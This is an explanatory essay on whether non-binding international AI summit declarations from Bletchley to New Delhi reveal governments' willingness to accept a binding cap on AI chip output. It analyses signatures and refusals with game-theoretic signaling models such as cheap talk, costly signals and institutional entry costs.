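# Non-binding AI summit declarations: cheap talk or costly signals of commitment?

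## AI summit declarations and the question of what a signature shows

AI summit declarations are public statements in which governments endorse shared aims for artificial intelligence without taking on legal obligations. Four international summits have produced them since November 2023, at Bletchley Park in Britain, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Between them, the signatories include the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, and most of the countries whose firms are essential to making advanced computer chips. A signature commits a government to very little, but it may show something about what that government would accept later. How much it shows matters to anyone who hopes to negotiate a binding treaty on AI.

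The summits have no founding treaty. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) describes an improvised sequence of meetings that relies heavily on each host. A country may therefore be missing from a list of signatories because it refused to sign or because the host did not invite it. "Signature" is also a loose term, since the Bletchley text lists countries "represented" at the meeting, while the New Delhi text lists "endorsing" countries.

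### The four declarations

The first summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, including China and the United States, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The declaration mainly concerns "frontier" AI, meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. The signatories acknowledged that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to identify risks of shared concern, build risk-based national policies and support an international network of research on frontier safety. They qualified these undertakings by saying that they would act "as appropriate" and that their approaches might differ with national circumstances. They only encouraged the companies that build frontier models to be open about how they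 measure and control dangerous capabilities.

The Seoul summit produced two government texts with different signatories. On 21 May 2024 the leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the main one, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). China was not among them, and the Netherlands took part only through the EU. The leaders supported creating AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced models, and called for national rules that work well together. They also took note of separate safety commitments by AI companies. The next day ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative issued their own statement, which listed the Netherlands in its own right but again did not include China (The World and Japan Database, 2024). The ministers also promised to work on thresholds for severe risk.

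By the Paris summit in February 2025, the agenda had widened to include jobs, culture and energy. The Paris statement's priorities included broader access to AI, innovation without market concentration, and sustainability. Safety received one short paragraph, mostly praise for the two earlier summits. China signed, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Counts of the signatories vary. ThePrint reported 58 countries plus the European Union and the African Union, and Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gave 61 countries and the same two bodies. The early list in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has 58 country entries, but Estonia appears twice, which leaves 57. The same list includes the AI company Hugging Face, the French university Sciences Po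 and a European consumer organization, none of which would appear as a signatory to a treaty between governments.

India released the New Delhi Declaration late on Saturday 21 February 2026, a day later than expected, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The United States signed this time, as did China, the United Kingdom, Russia and Iran. The signatories recognized the importance of worker training, energy-efficient systems, and wider and cheaper access to AI resources. On security, they recognized "industry-led voluntary measures". The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "safety". MeriTalk, a US government technology news outlet, judged that this framing matched the Trump administration's positions.

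The number of New Delhi signatories rose after the declaration's release. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 88 at release, comprising 86 countries and two international organizations. A slightly later list, in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), adds Bangladesh, for a total of 89. The two organizations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gave the total on 24 February as 91, which works out to 89 countries and the same two organizations. New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, printed the same total in March.

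### Other meetings in 2026, and the next summit

New Delhi hosted the only summit of this series in 2026, but governments also met about AI elsewhere. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) surveys several of these meetings. Leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, discussed AI with company executives at Évian in June. Later that month, the United States and 34 other nations signed a joint statement in Washington in favor of a pro-growth approach to AI. All 193 UN members had a seat at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. That same month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. On 15 November, ten countries, including Japan and South Korea, signed a US-led declaration in San Francisco on AI supply chains, according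 to IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026).

The UN dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027. The next summit in the Bletchley series, the fifth, follows in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The United Arab Emirates is due to host the 2028 summit (Digital Watch, *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*, 2026).

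### Declarations, treaties and ratification

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 essentially defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that international law governs, whatever its title. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the minutes of a meeting, signed by the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, were a binding agreement because the ministers had recorded commitments in them. A text titled "declaration" could in principle be a treaty too.

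None of the four summit declarations is legally binding. The Bletchley text and the Seoul leaders' text contain no "shall", no clause on entry into force and no procedure for dealing with a breach. They use verbs such as "affirm", "resolve" and "support". For Paris, there is direct evidence of what one signatory intended. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that the European Commission told EU member governments beforehand that the summit statements would be a "non-binding instrument". At New Delhi, the signatories used the words "voluntary and non-binding" for the guidelines and initiatives they welcomed, and both Fortune and MeriTalk described the declaration itself as non-binding. In what follows, "declaration" means a text that governments endorse publicly without creating legal obligations.

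Signing means something different for a treaty. A signature on most major treaties shows that a government approves the text and intends to take it further. It does not yet bind the state to the treaty's terms, although under the Vienna Convention the state must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. States usually consent to the terms by ratifying the treaty, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must approve. A state may sign a treaty and never ratify it. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate voted it down in 1999 and the country has never ratified it.

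A government can usually endorse a declaration without asking its parliament, because declarations don't need to be ratified. Even in the EU, where the member governments had to agree, the formal vote on the Paris statement was quick. It opened on 5 February 2025 and closed the following evening with every delegation in favor, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), although officials had discussed drafts during January. Treaties take longer. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Switzerland, the host of the next summit, signed it in March 2025. Ratification is a separate step, which SATW's *Geneva as a stage* lists among the country's plans for regulating AI.

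### A cap on AI chip output

The Council of Europe's convention deals mainly with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A legally binding limit on what a state's own firms may produce or sell is a harder test of a government's willingness to commit. The running example here is a cap on the output of AI chips, the specialized processors that companies use by the hundreds of thousands to train and run large models.

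Such a cap is hypothetical. The parties to a treaty would define which chips count, probably by performance. They would then agree on a yearly ceiling, for example on the combined computing power of all the AI chips that factories in their territories may make, and divide it among themselves. Each party would need a domestic law to hold its firms to its share, with production licenses, reporting duties and penalties. The parties would also need a way to check one another's figures. If demand exceeded the ceiling, firms would have to turn away orders they could have filled, and their governments would lose some of the associated tax revenue and investment.

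The consent of four places besides the United States and China would matter a great deal, because the supply chain for these chips is so concentrated:

- Taiwan is home to TSMC, the contract manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those that the American company Nvidia designs.
- South Korea has two firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, that dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data.
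- The Netherlands has ASML, the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the finest circuits.
- Japan supplies much of the world's silicon wafers, light-sensitive chemicals and other chipmaking equipment.

A cap without Taiwan would leave out most of the production it was meant to limit. The other three matter less directly. If the Netherlands or Japan stayed outside, their firms could keep equipping new factories in countries that had not joined, and South Korea could supply memory for the chips made there. Staying out could also be profitable, since any producer outside the cap would face less competition.

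The table shows which of these governments, and of the two leading AI powers, endorsed each text.

| | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul leaders 2024 | Seoul ministers 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | no | no | no | no | no |
| South Korea | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Japan | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Netherlands | yes | through the EU | yes | yes | yes |
| United States | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
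| China | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

This record is of little help in predicting who would accept a cap. South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have endorsed nearly everything, so their signatures give no reason to think any one of them is more willing than the others. Taiwan's blank row is not evidence of unwillingness either, because most governments do not recognize Taiwan as a state and it usually takes part in international arrangements by some special route. For instance, it belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory". When the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains, in June 2026, Taiwan endorsed the initiative's principles in a separate joint statement, as Tanner and colleagues noted. A treaty on chip output would need a similar arrangement for Taiwan.

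### The question as one of inference

Suppose South Korea endorses a declaration on AI safety, and another government that hopes to negotiate a chip cap wants to know what the endorsement shows. Political scientists who study signaling, the ways in which states reveal or hide their intentions, would call South Korea the sender, the state that speaks or acts. The other government is the receiver, the one that draws a conclusion, though a private analyst could also be a receiver. The receiver wants to learn the sender's type, a hidden trait that in this case is whether the sender would accept a binding limit and then keep it.

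A government's type, meaning its underlying willingness to keep a commitment, can change with an election. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government signed the Bletchley declaration for Britain, and its Labour successor refused to sign in Paris. The wording of the text also matters. The United States refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi under the same president.

The receiver begins with some estimate of the sender's type, based on its industry, its politics and its past conduct. A signature should raise that estimate only to the extent that willing states are more likely to sign than unwilling ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact:

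odds of willingness after signing = odds before × (chance that a willing state signs ÷ chance that an unwilling state signs)

In a hypothetical example, the receiver starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that South Korea would accept a cap. If 95 percent of willing states and 90 percent of unwilling ones would sign the declaration, South Korea's signature raises that estimate to about 10.5 percent. If only 30 percent of unwilling states would sign, it raises the estimate to about 26 percent. The receiver therefore needs to know how many of the signatories would have signed even if they never intended to accept a limit, which a list of signatories doesn't show. That share is probably high for the New Delhi declaration, because nothing in the text would require a chipmaker to produce less, and the signatories' stated wish for cheaper and wider access to AI resources is more consistent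 with producing more.

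## Cheap talk: when a statement that costs nothing carries information

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide, cheap talk is a message that costs the sender nothing to send or to contradict later. In everyday speech the term means empty talk, but the economists Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argued that it need not be empty. Cheap talk has no direct effect on what anyone gains or loses, but listeners act on what they hear, and their actions can matter a great deal to the speaker.

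Farrell and Rabin give the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability, and an employer who does not. The employer has a demanding job that suits an able person and an undemanding one that suits a less able person. Suppose Sally would be bored in the undemanding job if she were able and overwhelmed in the demanding one if she were not. She then has no reason to lie, and the employer can just ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, she will always claim to be able, so the employer learns nothing. Her statement costs the same in both cases, but it carries information only if she wants the employer to believe the truth.

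A message can be cheap talk even if the sender later loses something because of it. The political scientist Robert Trager uses an example to distinguish cheap talk from costly signals in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010). A message that the sender must pay $100 to send is a costly signal, while a free message that leads the receiver to take $100 from the sender is cheap talk.

Signing a summit declaration is close to cheap talk, because it takes little beyond officials' time and no court can enforce the declaration. Voters or allies might still punish a government that broke its word, which would make signing costly, but the theory is easiest to follow if we assume they won't.

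### Crawford and Sobel's model

Governments usually share some interests but not others. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled how much an informed sender can tell a receiver in that situation. A 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture works through the standard case, which a cap on AI chips can illustrate.

Let t be the amount of restraint that a chipmaking government, the sender, would accept for its own industry, from 0 for none to 1 for a severe cap. The sender knows t, but the receiver, a second chipmaking government, considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. After hearing the sender's message, the receiver chooses y, the restraint it will impose on its own industry. It wants y to equal t, so its loss is (y − t)². The sender wants y to exceed t by a fixed amount b, called the bias, so the sender's loss is (y − t − b)². Both governments know b.

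An exact report of t would not be credible. If the receiver believed every number it heard, a sender with t = 0.5 and b = 0.1 would report 0.6. If the receiver subtracted 0.1 from every report to correct for this, the sender would report 0.7. Farrell and Rabin explain that vaguer messages can be credible because the only exaggerations available may be too large to tempt the sender.

Suppose the sender says "low" when t is below some boundary x and "high" when it is above. The receiver's best response to each message is the midpoint of the matching range, which is x/2 for "low" and (1 + x)/2 for "high". A sender exactly at the boundary must find the two responses equally good, since otherwise senders just to one side of it would switch messages. Its preferred response, x + b, must therefore lie halfway between them:

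x + b = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], so x = 1/2 − 2b

With b = 0.1, the boundary between "low" and "high" is 0.3. The receiver responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. A government with t = 0.2 would most like a response of 0.3, which is a little more restraint than "low" produces. But 0.15 is much closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, so the government truthfully says "low".

A third message is not possible at this level of bias. By the same reasoning about boundaries, each range has to be 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.1, three ranges would have to be more than 0, 0.4 and 0.8 long, which add up to more than the whole scale. With b = 0.05, three messages do fit, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. In general, k different messages are possible only if b is less than 1/[2k(k − 1)]. For two messages the limit is 1/4, where the boundary falls to 0, no sender says "low", and the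 receiver learns nothing from the message. The receiver also learns nothing at any larger bias.

Talk therefore becomes more informative as interests align. A sender with a small bias gains little by claiming to be one step higher than it is, so the steps can be narrow. When the bias is large, even a small exaggeration is attractive, and only wide steps deter it. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that, under certain assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided they settle on the most informative way of communicating.

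Communication can fail even when the bias is small. If the receiver ignores every message, the sender may as well say anything, and the receiver is then right to ignore it. Game theorists call this "babbling". Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. It is more plausible in summit diplomacy, where a government that expects nobody to take a declaration seriously has little reason to be careful about what it signs.

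The bias probably differs greatly between parts of a declaration. Governments that want to test AI models for dangerous capabilities mostly gain from honest exchanges about how to do so. On chip output the bias is likely to be large, because a chipmaking country gains orders when its competitors produce less, whether or not it would limit its own production. The same signature could therefore be fair evidence that a government is willing to share test methods but almost no evidence that it would accept a cap on chip output.

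### Promises that the speaker would want to keep

Many scholars of international relations doubt that rivals can learn anything from each other's costless statements. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008), in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, summarize the usual argument that states can win better terms by bluffing about their resolve, so their opponents discount what they say. Several writers have described exceptions.

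Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to statements about what the speaker intends to do. A statement is "self-signaling" if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is "self-committing" if the speaker, once believed, has a reason to carry it out. Telling a friend "I'm going to this restaurant" passes both tests if the two want to eat together. A promise to work hard on a joint project fails both if each partner does better by slacking, whatever the other does. The speaker wants the partner to work hard whether or not the promise is true, and has no reason to keep it.

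Farrell and Rabin's example of two competing firms resembles the problem of a chip cap. One firm tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Each could then hold its output down for as long as the other does and return to full production if the other cheats. If both firms care enough about future profits, neither gains by cheating, so the proposal is self-committing. But it is not self-signaling, because a firm that plans to cheat also wants its rival to cut output and would make the same offer. Farrell and Rabin nevertheless warn that such talk may be harmful, noting that antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices and that experiments generally support this caution.

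A promise to limit chip output if others did so would be in the same position, provided that governments could see one another's production figures and respond to cheating. Otherwise each would do better by cheating, and the promise would not be self-committing either. None of the four summit texts contains such a promise, and the Bletchley declaration does not require signatories even to consider a production limit. The declaration's support for an international research network is closer to the restaurant example, because a government that wants to take part gains when others expect it to.

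### Reputation for honesty

Anne Sartori argued in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) that states avoid bluffing because they want to be believed in later disputes. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2010) retells one of her cases, from 1968. If President Lyndon Johnson had made an empty threat over Czechoslovakia, the United States could have gained a reputation for bluffing, and its commitment to Berlin would have become less credible. Johnson did better to admit that Czechoslovakia mattered less. Sartori points out in *Roundtable XI-16* (Maddux, Hall and colleagues, 2020), a set of reviews of Trager's later book on diplomacy, that her argument applies to dictatorships as well as democracies.

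Some scholars doubt that reputations work this way, though Trager thinks the diplomatic record supports the idea. Concern for reputation can keep a speaker honest only if others can catch the speaker in a lie. The New Delhi declaration gives them almost nothing to check, because it contains no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah reported. The qualification "as appropriate" in the Bletchley text also makes compliance hard to check, since a government that did nothing could say that nothing was appropriate. The Seoul ministers' promise to work on thresholds for severe risk exposes the signatories somewhat more, because others can ask whether they did the work. But even a government that kept this promise to protect its reputation would only be showing that it keeps small promises about research and policy, which is weak evidence that it would keep a promise to impose a costly limit on its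 industry.

### Statements that give something up

Trager's work concerns statements that put a benefit at risk. In the fall of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately that it could not guarantee its neutrality. Germany had spent no money and made no public pledge, but from then on Russia expected it to support Austria-Hungary. Trager argues that Russia believed the reply because making it was risky for Germany. A state that sees another as hostile may look for new allies, build up its arms or strike first. Germany would have had no reason to run those risks if it cared little about Austria-Hungary.

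A state can also show resolve by giving up a compromise. In 1859 Austria demanded that Piedmont, a kingdom in northern Italy, disarm, and rejected a compromise in which Austria would have pulled its troops back from the border in return. Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, argues that this refusal was informative because Piedmont was much more likely to accept the compromise than the full demand. Similarly, when Iraq offered in February 1991 to leave Kuwait in 21 days, the United States insisted on seven, too few for the Iraqi army to take its equipment. This made a partial Iraqi concession less likely, so insisting made sense only if the faster timetable mattered a great deal to the United States.

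The argument holds only if both sides gain from a peaceful settlement and the larger demand is less likely to succeed, even when the other side believes it. Signing a summit declaration does not fit this pattern, because the signatory gives up no other option. It can still expand its chip industry and reject a treaty. A government would come closer to the pattern if it refused to join a weak text and held out for one with production limits, since it would risk ending up with no agreement.

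When states negotiate over several issues, one can also make its claim on one issue more credible by conceding another. Trager cites President John F. Kennedy's remark to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1961 that they were "not now talking about Laos", which implied that Laos mattered less to the United States than Berlin. In Trager's numerical example, one state initially sees a 60 percent chance that its opponent would fight over a given issue. If the opponent says that this issue matters and another does not, the state becomes certain that the opponent would fight over the first. If the opponent says that both matter, the estimated chance that it would fight for both rises only from 36 to 69 percent, because opponents that care about neither issue say the same thing.

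Endorsing a whole summit text is like saying that everything matters. The New Delhi signatories endorsed worker training, energy efficiency, security and wider access without having to say which of these they would give up for another. A government that endorsed joint research but openly ruled out limits on its chipmakers would reveal more about its position on both.

Most of Trager's cases concern what a state intends to do in the coming days, weeks or months. Marcus Holmes, another reviewer in the *Roundtable*, asks whether the same inferences would hold for a much longer problem, such as a nuclear program, during which intentions can change. This difficulty applies to AI treaties in particular, because governments would probably need years to negotiate a chip cap and would then have to keep it through several elections.

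### Why a refusal can be stronger evidence than a signature

Bayes' rule applies to refusals as well as signatures. In an invented example, a receiver thinks that 10 percent of governments would accept a binding limit, and that 98 percent of the willing governments and 90 percent of the unwilling would sign a given declaration. The table shows what the receiver would expect from 1,000 such governments.

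| | Sign | Refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Unwilling | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Share willing | 10.8% | 2.2% | 10% |

A signature raises the estimate from 10 percent to about 10.8 percent, while a refusal lowers it to about 2.2 percent. The average of the two new estimates, weighted by how often each occurs, must equal the original 10 percent. Signing is about ten times as common as refusing here, so a refusal shifts the estimate about ten times as far. Crawford and Sobel's model has a similar asymmetry. With a bias of 0.1, a message of "low" narrows the sender's position to a range 0.3 wide, while "high" leaves a range 0.7 wide.

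However, a refusal to sign can be a good sign, even when refusals are rare. Suppose the text is so weak that 20 percent of willing governments refuse it in protest, while only 10 percent of unwilling ones refuse. A refusal would then raise the estimated chance that a government is willing from 10 to about 18 percent, and a signature would lower it to about 9 percent. To interpret a refusal, the receiver has to know why the government refused.

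### The Paris refusals

The United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris statement in February 2025, for different stated reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech there against excessive regulation of AI. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

The American refusal fits the table well. A government that objects to regulation in general is unlikely to accept a cap on its chip industry, and the refusal is further evidence that the United States is unlikely to accept one. It should have only slightly lowered anyone's estimate of the chance of acceptance, because the administration's views were already well known and the estimate was presumably already low.

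Britain's explanation, by contrast, suggests that its government wanted a more substantial text, which is consistent with its having hosted the Bletchley summit 15 months earlier. But the explanation was cheap talk, because a government that mainly wanted to stay close to the United States could have given the same reasons. Unlike Austria in 1859, Britain made no specific larger demand that others could have accepted or rejected, so its refusal is weak evidence in either direction.

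### The American signature at New Delhi

A year later the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, but it probably had not become more willing to accept international limits, judging by what its officials said at the summit. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected global governance of AI. He favored separate rules for each sector, based on updates to existing law, according to MeriTalk. He also referred to Vance's effort in Paris to turn the discussion "from safety to opportunity".

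The declaration's text had changed more than the American position. Both declarations favored wider access to AI, but the New Delhi text referred to "industry-led voluntary measures," which a government wary of regulation could easily endorse. The United States may also have wanted to please the Indian hosts. It could have signed for any of these reasons without becoming more willing to accept a binding limit.

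The American signature is more useful as evidence about the declaration. A government that openly rejects global governance of AI was comfortable signing it, so a receiver should give less weight to the other signatures, including those of chipmaking countries such as South Korea and Japan.

Kratsios's statement was as costless as the signature but more informative. A government that hoped others would restrain their industries first would have had some reason to sound cooperative, and he did the opposite. The statement could still have been a bargaining position or an appeal to supporters at home, so it does not prove that the United States would refuse every treaty.

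### Calls for restraint at the UN in September 2026

World leaders took up AI again at the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Aguirre (2026) summarizes the week in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on AI. On 21 September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address. President Emmanuel Macron of France and President Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls, while President Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

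Guterres had no chip industry to restrain, so his speech is not evidence of any state's willingness to restrain its own. Macron and Stubb do lead states, but their calls are not self-signaling. The companies that a strict limit would affect most are largely American, Chinese, Taiwanese and South Korean, so a European leader could sincerely want them to slow down and still resist limits on firms at home. Macron's position is somewhat more informative about AI models than about chips, because France has a prominent model developer, Mistral, but does not make the most advanced AI processors.

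The declaration on human control had far fewer signatories than the New Delhi one. Signing a text that few states endorse can be stronger evidence of commitment than signing one that nearly all endorse, but only if the other states stayed away because they were less committed. Some may never have been invited. A general principle of human control also does not require any government to limit production.

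Trump's rejection repeated what Kratsios had told the New Delhi summit seven months earlier, so it adds little to a receiver's estimate of American willingness. But it supports the view that the United States signed in New Delhi because the text suited it.

Aguirre, who heads the institute, welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but wanted governments to act on them. He asked every country to require licenses for AI systems, make companies liable for harm and shut out those that could not meet basic safety requirements. A government that did this would impose costs on firms in its own market, whereas leaders could give speeches in New York without doing so.

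## Costly signals: how a price separates willing states from unwilling ones

A costly signal is an act or pledge whose cost a willing state would bear and an unwilling one would not. By Bayes' rule, the signal is stronger evidence of willingness because the cost makes an unwilling state less likely to send it. Expense alone does not make a signal stronger evidence. For example, a lavish summit is no evidence that a government would limit its chipmakers if the government would gladly pay for the summit whether or not it would ever limit them.

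### Spence's job market

The standard theory comes from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which considers an employer who cannot tell able applicants from less able ones before hiring them. It distinguishes indices, such as age, which applicants cannot choose, from signals, such as education, which they can. Spence borrowed both terms from Robert Jervis, a scholar of international relations. The size of a state's chip industry is an index, at least in the short run, while signing a text or passing a law is a signal.

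In Spence's example, a less able worker is worth 1 to the employer and an able one is worth 2. Reaching education level y costs the less able worker y but the able one only y/2, because studying comes more easily. Education teaches nothing useful. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached some level y* and 1 to everyone else. The less able stay away from education, and the able acquire it, if:

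2 − y* < 1 and 2 − y*/2 > 1, so 1 < y* < 2

At y* = 1.5, education would leave a less able applicant with 0.5 and an able one with 1.25, compared with the 1 either would get without it. Only the able applicant gains from education, so the employer can infer ability from it, even though education has not made anyone more productive.

The example works because the same schooling costs one group less than the other. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the prize, calls it a fundamental insight that signaling can succeed only if its cost differs enough among the senders. A higher price is not always better. Raising y* from 1.1 to 1.9 costs able workers more but gives the employer no new information, and above 2 nobody studies.

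Education can also fail as a signal if the employer thinks it is unrelated to ability and pays everyone the average wage. Nobody then has a reason to study, so the employer never sees evidence against this belief. A signal can also lose its value when it becomes easier to produce. In *When trusted signals collapse*, Stafford describes a study of a job market in which AI language models made good applications easy to write. The study estimated that wages would drop by 5 percent and that less able workers would gain an advantage over more able ones.

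### Sinking costs and tying hands

In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling argued that states could make their commitments more credible by tying their own hands (Reiter 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*). *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compares this method with sinking costs. Mobilizing troops sinks costs, because the money is gone whatever happens next. A public threat ties a leader's hands if voters would punish a retreat, since that penalty arises only if the leader fails to follow through.

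Fearon modeled a government that wants to convince a challenger that it would fight. He found that leaders never bluff with either kind of signal in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behavior. If a modest signal were convincing, irresolute leaders would send it too, and the challenger would stop believing it. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged as a puzzle that the logic ruling out bluffing in the model does not seem to operate in every real case.

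The result depends on leaders being able to choose a signal large enough to deter a bluffer. A summit declaration does not offer that choice. Every signatory endorses the same text and gives up equally little by signing, so a government willing to accept a chip cap cannot use the declaration to distinguish itself from one that is unwilling.

Real acts rarely fit only one of Fearon's two classes. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2004) argues that mobilization belongs to both. It costs money whatever the outcome, and improves the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive compared with backing down. Slantchev found it difficult to think of a purely sunk military cost, but suggested that exercises far from the likely war zone might qualify. Similarly, a government that sets up an office to license chip production spends money it cannot recover and also makes a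 later cap easier to run.

These models concern threats, whereas a government that accepts a cap promises restraint. A leader whose threat succeeds need not carry it out, but a government that keeps to a cap must turn away orders every year, so the promise is expensive even for a government that intends to keep it.

### A model of joining an institution

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, included both kinds of cost in a model closer to a treaty on chips. State A decides whether to join an institution. State B, an existing member, then decides whether to cooperate with A. If B cooperates, A either cooperates in return or reneges, benefiting from B's cooperation while breaking its own commitment. A can be reliable or unreliable, and only A knows which. Under a cap, B would cooperate by limiting its chip output, and A would renege by filling the orders B turned away.

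State A pays a sunk entry cost, z, when it joins. If it then reneges, it also pays a penalty, c, which is a tied-hands cost. Suppose cooperation is worth 8 to a reliable state and 3 to an unreliable one, reneging is worth 10 to either, and the penalty is 5. Reneging then yields 10 − 5 = 5, so the reliable state cooperates and receives 8, while the unreliable state reneges because cooperating would yield only 3.

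If B cooperates with new members, joining is therefore worth 8 to a reliable state and 5 to an unreliable one, before subtracting the entry cost. The entry cost determines which of them join.

| Entry cost | Reliable state | Unreliable state | What B learns when A joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Joins and cooperates | Joins and reneges | Nothing |
| Between 5 and 8 | Joins and cooperates | Stays out | A is reliable |
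| Above 8 | Stays out | Stays out | No state joins |

The first row holds only if B already trusts A enough to cooperate. Suppose B would gain 5 if A cooperated and lose 5 if A reneged. B then needs at least a 50 percent chance that A is reliable, but starts at only 20 percent. If every state joined, B would refuse to cooperate, and joining would not be worth even a small entry cost. In Martin's equilibrium, unreliable states therefore join only some of the time (in this example, a quarter of the time). Among 100 states, all 20 reliable ones and 20 of the 80 unreliable ones would join, so joining would raise B's estimate from 20 to 50 percent. With an entry cost of 1, B would cooperate one time in five, just often enough to make unreliable states indifferent about joining.

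Signing can thus be informative to a skeptical receiver even when the cost is low, but only if it has a net cost. An unreliable government will always sign if it values the little goodwill it earns from the summit's host more than the entry cost. This is a realistic worry about summit declarations.

### The model applied to a declaration

For a declaration, both the entry cost and the penalty are close to zero. Any state can sign, so a signature no longer separates reliable states from unreliable ones. With almost no penalty, reneging is worth the full 10, more than the 8 a reliable state gets by cooperating, so even a reliable state would renege. B can foresee this and does not cooperate with anyone.

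A higher entry cost alone would not separate willing states from unwilling ones. Without a penalty, B's trust is worth 10 to both types of state, because both would exploit it. Both would therefore pay any entry cost below 10, and neither would pay more. Governments could add years of meetings and expensive preparations to a summit process and still not learn which states would keep to a cap.

The penalty has to exceed 2 before the reliable state keeps its word. If it exceeds 7, the unreliable state does too, and B no longer needs to know which type it faces. Martin notes that governments often avoid very strong penalties, probably because a member that suffered an unexpected shock might then leave the institution. Members of a chip cap might fear being held to it during a war or a sudden shortage.

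The model leaves out repeated dealings, which could create a penalty without a court. If A overproduced, B could respond by raising its own output, as with Farrell and Rabin's two competing firms, provided it had reliable figures for A's output.

### Evidence from other institutions

Martin's model implies that institutions that cost nothing to join will have many members, and that these members will often break their commitments. The New Delhi declaration's 91 endorsements fit the first prediction, but the second is hard to test because the text lacks concrete commitments.

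Trade agreements offer a fuller comparison. Former colonies could once join the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade with almost no bargaining. After the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, applicants faced long negotiations and had to rewrite many of their laws. Mexico reached an accession agreement in 1979 but decided not to implement it, and the agreement it negotiated in 1985 required far longer and more precise commitments. Members also tailor their demands to the applicant, as the model predicts. However, they would have reason to bargain hard even with an applicant they fully trusted, because its tariff cuts benefit their exporters.

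Martin cites a statistical analysis by Yoram Haftel of bilateral investment treaties, in which countries promise to protect each other's investors. Haftel found that foreign investment in developing countries responded to treaties that both sides had ratified but not to those they had only signed. Investors evidently put little weight on a signature that did not yet bind anyone. A declaration should carry even less weight because no government will ever ratify it.

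### Four kinds of cost

Fearon's sunk and tied-hands costs differ in when the sender incurs them and in whether they depend on what the sender does later. Quek (2020) pointed out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that these two distinctions allow four combinations.

| | The sender pays whatever follows | The amount depends on whether the sender keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost, recovered if the sender keeps its word |
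| Paid later | Installment cost | Tied-hands cost, paid only if the sender breaks its word |

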